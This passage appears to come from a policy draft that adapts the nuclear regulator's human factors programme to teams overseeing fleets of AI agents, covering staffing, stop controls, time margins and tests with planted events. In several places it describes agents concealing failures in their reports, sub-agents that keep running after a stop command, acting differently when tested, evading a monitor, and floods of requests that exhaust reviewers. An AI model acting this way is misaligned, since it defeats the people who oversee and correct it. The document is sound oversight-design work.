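| Validation | A test plan with pass marks fixed in advance | The team and monitor catch 299 planted events without a miss | No. Published detection rates are far lower |
| Implementation | A comparison of the running system with the tested one | The model, monitor and permissions are the tested versions | Obtainable from software records |
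| Performance monitoring | Continuing tests and a list of changes that require a retest | Results stay above the pass mark | Little |

A reviewer could check several of these rows from documents alone. Most of the gaps are in rows that require measuring how well people perform.

### Learning from incidents

NUREG-0711's sources of operating experience translate fairly easily to AI systems. The predecessor systems are the previous model and the software that connects it to its tools, since a change in either can change how agents fail. The developer interviews its own on-call staff and finds out what happened at other companies that used similar agents.

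The public record is a weak source for this. Reid and colleagues note that general collections such as the AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor record harms only once they become public. Dramatic failures reach the record, as when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live production database. Subtler failures that companies discover internally rarely do, although they would be more useful to a designer. The nuclear industry had compiled a list of known human factors issues by 1996, but no such list exists for AI agents.

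The draft therefore requires the developer to include its own near misses, which should be plentiful wherever a monitor blocks thousands of actions a month. One of the works in Hatz's review recommends deciding in advance which events a company must report. The draft does this by making any action outside an agent's authorised scope reportable, whether or not it did harm. If staff could decide case by case, they would be under pressure to call an embarrassing event too minor to record.

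A finding from this review should then change later work, as it does for a reactor. OpenAI's responders, for example, let an evaluation continue in June 2026 after tracing an alert to it, but an evaluation can still reach systems it has no permission to touch. In the draft, this finding would have four effects:

- The task analysis records that a reviewer needs to know which systems the agent may contact.
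- The alert screen shows the permitted systems beside those the agent is contacting.
- The procedure states that an innocent source is not enough to dismiss an alert.
- The validation includes an alert with an innocent source and a forbidden target.

The issue stays open until the team catches that planted alert.

### Dividing the work between the team and the automation

The five levels of automation in NUREG-0711 can describe how much freedom the agents have. A developer might use all five in one fleet:

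| Action | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting an agent that the team stopped | Manual control | It needs human judgement, and nothing is lost by waiting |
| Releasing new code to customers | Shared operation: the agent writes and tests, and a developer releases | A person has to judge the effect on customers |
| Sending data to a new outside address | Operation by consent: the agent proposes, and a reviewer approves | The agent cannot take the data back |
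| Installing software packages | Operation by exception: the agent proceeds unless the package is new or recently changed | Most installations are routine |
| Blocking the use of a password or key that the task did not supply | Fully automatic | The agent could use it within seconds |

The allocation follows a rule that Reid and colleagues recommend. Automated policy handles low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are irreversible, novel or outside the organisation. The developer has to define these terms precisely. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and asked each to classify 125 agent actions. Their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.52). The pragmatic reviewer classified 87 of the actions as safe, and the cautious one classified 45 as safe. Although the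 reviewers were simulated, their disagreement shows how much two reasonable readings of "risky" can differ.

Turan's simulation suggests that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending only some, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In the model, a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity here. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 requests, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the system escalated everything, compared with 22% when it escalated 72% of actions.

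Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it, so a developer cannot get the right escalation rate from the study. Its conclusion also depends on a monitor that can tell which requests to leave out. But the study gives a reviewer a good reason to reject "a human approves everything" as an allocation.

Under criterion 6 of the NRC's allocation chapter, the team's functions also include noticing when the automation fails. If the monitor stops working, escalations may stop arriving, which would look the same to the team as having nothing to escalate. The developer could send the monitor a known dangerous action every few minutes and raise an alarm if the monitor doesn't respond.

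### Actions the safety argument relies on

No probabilistic risk assessment exists for a fleet of agents, so the draft identifies important human actions only by the deterministic method. It includes every action that the developer's safety argument depends on, just as NRC guidance includes every action credited in the accident analysis.

Suppose the developer argues that its agents cannot do serious harm to outside systems because the team would stop them in time. That argument depends on at least four actions. Someone has to recognise the attack, stop the agents involved, cancel any passwords or keys they obtained, and keep the agents stopped until the team understands the cause. It also depends on someone having set up the agents' internet permissions correctly, and a mistake there could happen weeks before the attack.

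A developer could shorten the list by leaving people out of its written argument while still depending on them. The reviewer can test for this by assuming that nobody ever performs a given action and asking whether the argument still holds. The test uses the idea behind risk achievement worth but needs no probabilities. However, it cannot rank the actions, so the developer has to treat all of them with equal care.

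For each action, the developer then compares the time to detect and stop the problem with the time to harm. In this example, an agent finds a key to another company's server and would need 60 minutes to copy private data from it:

| Step | Best estimate (minutes) | Slow (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags the activity | 2 | 10 |
| The escalation waits for a reviewer | 1 | 10 |
| The reviewer works out what is happening | 10 | 30 |
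| The reviewer decides to stop the agent | 2 | 10 |
| Every agent involved stops | 1 | 15 |
| **Time required** | **16** | **75** |
| **Time margin** | **44** | **−15** |

The two 30-minute limits in OpenAI's response rules would by themselves use up the whole hour.

The developer can gain more by changing the order of the steps than by hurrying the reviewer. If the monitor pauses the agent as soon as it flags the activity, the waiting, diagnosis and decision happen after the danger has stopped growing. The slow case then takes 25 minutes, which leaves a margin of 35 minutes. With 40 escalations an hour and pauses of about three minutes each, the developer would lose about two agent-hours of work every hour, which is negligible if it runs thousands of agents.

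Pausing first doesn't help if the monitor never flags the activity, and it is too late for an action that does harm in seconds, such as deleting a database. The automation has to block such commands before they run, or the agent must not have permission to issue them.

### Stopping agents and confirming that they stopped

Reviewers need more controls than a button that ends one process. Reid and colleagues list stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, withdrawing access to tools, reversing actions that have not yet taken effect, and forcing a return to manual operation. They also note that an agent can start other agents to do parts of its task, and these may keep running unsupervised after someone stops the first one. They propose a stop command that passes to every agent further down the chain, a time limit after which an agent shuts itself down, and a cap on how many agents can run at once.

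The valve light at Three Mile Island showed the electrical command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. A screen that reads "stopped" because someone pressed the stop button has the same defect. Under the draft, the display must use separate evidence, such as the number of processes still running and the traffic leaving the network. During validation, testers leave a planted sub-agent running after the stop command and check whether the team notices.

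The alert screen should let a reviewer decide without reading the agent's entire record. It would show the task, the instruction the agent received, its proposed action, what that action could affect, and which other agents are involved. The screen can also show the agent's own explanation, but the procedure should not let a reviewer approve an action based on it alone. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did, including reports that conceal failures.

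The procedure starts from symptoms, as emergency procedures at reactors do. For example, if an agent contacts a system that is not on its list of permitted systems, the reviewer keeps it paused without first having to find out why. Restarting the agent requires more evidence than stopping it, so the reviewer must first record what caused the activity and which systems the agent reached.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes some useful protections for this stage. The agent cannot create, suppress or avoid an escalation, and an approval permits only the exact action the person saw. If too many escalations arrive, the system narrows what agents may do or requires another approver. The record names the person who gave each approval. The proposal does not cover the quality of that person's judgement, so a developer that adopted it would still need the tests described below.

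### Working out the size of the team

Suppose the monitor sends the team 40 escalations an hour and each takes three minutes to review. That is two person-hours of work every hour. If reviewing may take up no more than 60% of a person's time, the team needs 2 ÷ 0.6 = 3.3 people, rounded up to four on shift. With five crews, round-the-clock cover takes 20 people.

Under the working-hour limits for reactor operators, 13 people would be barely enough to cover four positions around the clock. Five crews of four would each be on shift for 168 ÷ 5 = 33.6 hours a week, which leaves time for training, holidays and sickness.

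The figure of 40 an hour is plausible for a large developer. Anthropic's monitor blocked at least 21,000 actions in August 2026, or about 28 an hour. The company did not send each of these to a person. If it had, it would have needed a team almost as large as the one in this example.

An average can hide two problems. The first is that escalations arrive unevenly and reviewers get called away. If escalations arrive at random and review times vary as simple queueing models assume, an escalation would wait 16 seconds on average with four reviewers. If one of them has to manage an incident, the average wait rises to 80 seconds. If two do, work arrives as fast as the remaining two can handle it, and the queue keeps growing. The second problem is that a single fault can affect many agents at once. If 300 agents each trigger an escalation, four people would need almost four hours to review them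 individually, so the interface has to group related cases and let a reviewer pause them together.

The other problem is fatigue, because a limit of 60% controls how busy people are in an hour but not how many decisions they make in a shift. Four reviewers sharing 40 escalations an hour would each handle 80 in eight hours. In Turan's model, with a capacity of 50 decisions, each reviewer would begin to tire after five hours and would be catching only 40% of dangerous actions by the end of the shift. Keeping everyone below 50 would take seven people on each shift, or 35 people across five crews.

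Turan's numbers are assumptions, so the developer should find its own limit by comparing how many planted events reviewers catch early and late in a shift. The acceptance criterion for staffing would then set a maximum number of escalations per person as well as a maximum workload.

The team should be people who do not use the agents for their own work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users have to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. Reviewers also need to know the code and systems well enough to spot a bad action. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of the decisions for people to make, which keeps those skills in use.

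### Testing the team with planted events

The validation has two parts. The developer plants events among the team's normal escalations to measure how often the team and monitor catch a dangerous action. It also runs full exercises in which the team has to diagnose an unfamiliar problem and stop the agents involved.

The pass mark should come from the safety argument. If the developer expects ten dangerous attempts a year and will accept one success in ten years, the team and monitor together must catch 99% of attempts. Catching all of 299 planted events would support that rate at 95% confidence, by the zero-failure bound used for reactor crews. If the team misses one, it needs 473 events in total to support the same rate.

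This test is demanding. A team with a true detection rate of 99.5% for dangerous actions would get through 299 events without a miss only 22% of the time, and a team with a rate of 99.9% would do so 74% of the time. In Anthropic's study, the classifier and the human testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, or missed about 31 in 299. A developer with that detection rate could not make this safety argument. It would have to reduce the number of attempts, limit the damage an attempt could do, or add safeguards that fail in different ways.

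Several conditions determine what the 299 events prove:

- **The planted actions never run.** The testers remove the dangerous effect while keeping the appearance.
- **They start at the monitor.** If testers sent them straight to the reviewers, the result would say nothing about actions that the monitor misses.
- **They cover different kinds of danger.** With six kinds and about 50 events of each, the bound for any one kind is only 94%.
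- **Some harmless actions look dangerous.** A team could otherwise pass by refusing everything. Turan's collection includes harmless commands of this sort, such as deleting a folder of packages that anyone can download again.
- **Some events arrive during a flood.** An attacker could bury one dangerous request among many routine ones.

In Turan's simulation of such a flood, the attacker adds 50 routine actions before the dangerous one. A system that escalates 88% of routine actions sends the reviewer 44 of them, more than the assumed capacity of 25, and the dangerous action then succeeds about 40% of the time. A system that escalates 26% sends 13, and the attack fails. Both results follow directly from how the simulation assumes reviewers tire, so the developer has to repeat the test with its own staff.

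Near misses make good planted events because they really happened. Reid and colleagues advise having people judge these cases first with plenty of time, then comparing their answers with what reviewers catch under a normal load. The difference shows how much the load reduces what reviewers catch.

With 20 reviewers, 299 events come to about 15 each. A reviewer who misses 10% of dangerous actions would still catch all 15 one time in five, so the test supports a claim about the team but not about each member. The developer should also check which reviewers caught which actions, in case the escalations happened to reach the best reviewers.

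Full exercises can test what short events cannot. The developer might run one each quarter, with the normal night crew and an alert that seems to have a harmless cause. Afterwards the team reconstructs what the agents did, and the testers record how accurate the account is, how long it took and which handovers between agents it missed. A few exercises cannot establish a success rate, but they are a good way to expose a serious fault, as are small tests of reactor crews.

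### Retesting after a change

A developer may replace its model within weeks, much faster than a reactor's design changes. A new model can create dangers the monitor has never seen, or do the same harm faster. If the new model could copy the data in the earlier example in 20 minutes instead of 60, there would no longer be enough time in the slow case, even with an automatic pause.

The draft lists the changes that require a retest and what each retest covers:

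| Change | What the developer repeats |
|---|---|
| New model | Estimates of time to harm, recorded dangerous actions replayed through the monitor, and 299 planted events |
| New monitor or threshold | The replay, the staffing calculation and 299 planted events |
| New tool or permission for agents | Function allocation and the list of important human actions |
| New screen or procedure | A full exercise and a sample of planted events |
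| New team member | That person's own set of planted events |

The monitor's share of this work is quick, because a computer can replay thousands of recorded actions without any people.

Testing people is slower, because 299 planted events take 12.5 days at one an hour. Under the draft, the new model stays at a lower level of automation until the team has passed. For example, it may need consent for actions it could otherwise take by exception. That adds escalations, so the developer has to run fewer agents or bring in more reviewers during the test. If the model changed every three weeks, the fleet would spend about 60% of its time under these restrictions.

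The developer could instead plant three events an hour and finish in just over four days. Four reviewers would still be enough for the usual load, since 43 escalations an hour require 3.6 reviewers. But about one escalation in 14 would be a test, and reviewers who expect tests are likely to check more carefully than usual. A compromise is to test at the faster rate after a change, then plant a few events a day to see whether detection falls.

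### Obstacles and the best replies to them

Even if retests are quick, critics can argue that a nuclear process is too slow for AI, because the AP1000 retest came after a wait of more than two years. The NRC also expects a human factors programme to use proven technology, and a model released last month is not proven. The best reply is to approve the method once and repeat only the tests for each new model. A developer could then keep its approval through several models, provided each one passed. The newsletter writer aashishreddy similarly suggests that AI rules should apply to companies, as nuclear rules apply to licensed operators rather than individual reactor components. Approving the method once works for routine updates, but less well when a new model can do something the approved method doesn't cover.

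The uses of AI agents are also open-ended. Reid and colleagues explain that conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities before the system is approved, and that assessors often refuse to approve agents for this reason. But a reactor crew can also face more situations than anyone could list, so the NRC reviews a sample of them. The draft makes the sample more manageable by concentrating on the points where agents can affect the outside world, such as network connections, passwords and production systems. Whatever task an agent attempts, it would have to pass through one of these points to harm another company. This approach works less well for harm that looks like ordinary work, such as a subtle flaw in code that a developer later releases.

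Federal rules require reactor operators to train on a simulator that matches their plant, but no standard simulator exists for AI operators. AI developers have some advantages over nuclear plants. They can copy their own software exactly and insert harmless tests into daily work, whereas nobody can stage an accident in a running reactor. But they cannot copy the internet or other companies' responses. Reid and colleagues add that groups of agents may behave differently each time they start from the same state, so one successful exercise is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

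An AI system might also behave differently when it is being tested. This would seriously undermine an estimate of how often agents attempt something dangerous, but it matters less for measuring the team, because testers write the planted actions themselves and do not need an agent to misbehave. The remaining weakness is that real agents might hide their actions better than the testers do. Reid and colleagues warn that training agents against a monitor's scores can teach them to evade it, and recommend keeping those scores out of training. The draft would make this a condition of relying on the monitor.

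The draft covers only the developer's own team. Most people who use agents have no licence, and licensing them all would be impractical. A reviewer can still reject a safety argument that relies on ordinary users to catch dangerous actions, unless the developer has tested users like them. The general licence for operators at self-reliant plants under Part 53 is a partial precedent, because safety at those plants does not depend on the operators' skill.

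The hardest obstacle is the lack of a regulator with the NRC's powers. The NRC could have kept the AP1000 from operating if its crews had never passed, but a developer that fails its own test can lower the pass mark. Some works Hatz reviews propose private auditors under public supervision, and customers or insurers could also require the results. Publishing the pass mark before the test would make lowering it embarrassing. These measures could make the results more trustworthy, but none of them can stop a developer from operating a system that fails.

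### Outcome targets and automation without an operator

Under an approach called affirmative safety, a regulator could skip the twelve elements and set a target, such as no more than one serious incident in ten years. Developers could meet it however they liked, and the rule would not go out of date when the technology changed.

It is difficult to prove that a developer has met the target. Showing with 95% confidence that incidents occur no more than once in ten years would take 30 years without one. Ten similar developers could together produce that record in three years, but their models would have changed many times by then. A developer that fails to notice its incidents would also appear to be the safest. Targets are more useful for things that happen often enough to count, such as planted events caught or minutes taken to stop an agent. The draft uses targets of this kind, and a regulator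 could adopt them without the rest of the draft.

The other option is to design a system that needs no timely human action, as with the reactors in an NRC draft, which rely on natural physical processes. For agents, the closest equivalent is a computer with no outside connection, where they cannot attack another company however they behave. A lighter review would make sense for a fleet of agents confined this way. Morrow and Hughes Green report that the NRC is preparing a similar track, Part 57, for microreactors and other low-consequence designs.

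An automatic monitor gives much weaker protection than having no connection, because it has to recognise each dangerous action. If two monitors each miss 11% of dangerous actions and fail independently, together they would miss about 1.2%. But monitors built from similar language models may make the same mistakes. If the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, the pair lets through 5.5%. Part 53 also covers whether a credible human error could disable the safety features, and one wrong network setting might disable them for a fleet of agents.

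A developer should still prefer automation for anything that can do harm within minutes, since no team could respond reliably in that time. The developer can also reduce what the team has to catch by letting agents connect only to approved addresses. If the agents need the open internet, some dangerous actions will look legitimate to any monitor, and the developer will need people who can tell the difference and have been tested on it.
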